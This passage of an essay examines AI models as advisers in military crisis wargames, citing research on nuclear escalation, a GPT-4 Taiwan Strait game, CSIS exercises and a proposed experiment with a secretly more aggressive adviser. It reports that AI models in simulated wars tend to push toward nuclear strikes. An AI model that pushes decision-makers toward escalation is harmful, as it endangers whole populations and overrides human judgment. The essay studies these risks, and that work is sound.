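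Time pressure probably makes checking harder. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs reports that Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton University, says very short timelines may give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. Zhao adds that it is uncertain how far major powers use AI in real military decisions, as opposed to wargames. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

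Advice can also add useful options. In the Taiwan Strait game, GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communication that the human team had not considered. According to Jaffer and Jones, the players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if an AI assistant had raised them. GPT-4 also ignored some questions, so the players would have needed to check its work.

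The CSIS exercises are more reassuring. Players chose similar responses whether or not they knew a rival's AI capabilities, and CSIS concludes that AI poses no risks on its own. But with 29 players in two groups, the exercises could have detected only a large difference. More importantly, they varied what players knew about the rival's AI, so they provide little evidence about what happens when players' own AI gives them bad advice.

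A better test would put two human teams in the same crisis, each with a model as its adviser, and secretly make one adviser more aggressive. The experimenter could measure how often that team follows the advice and whether the other team, whose adviser is unchanged, escalates in response. This would keep people at the centre of the game, as Panda and Reddie want, and show how much a model's behaviour affects the opposing team.
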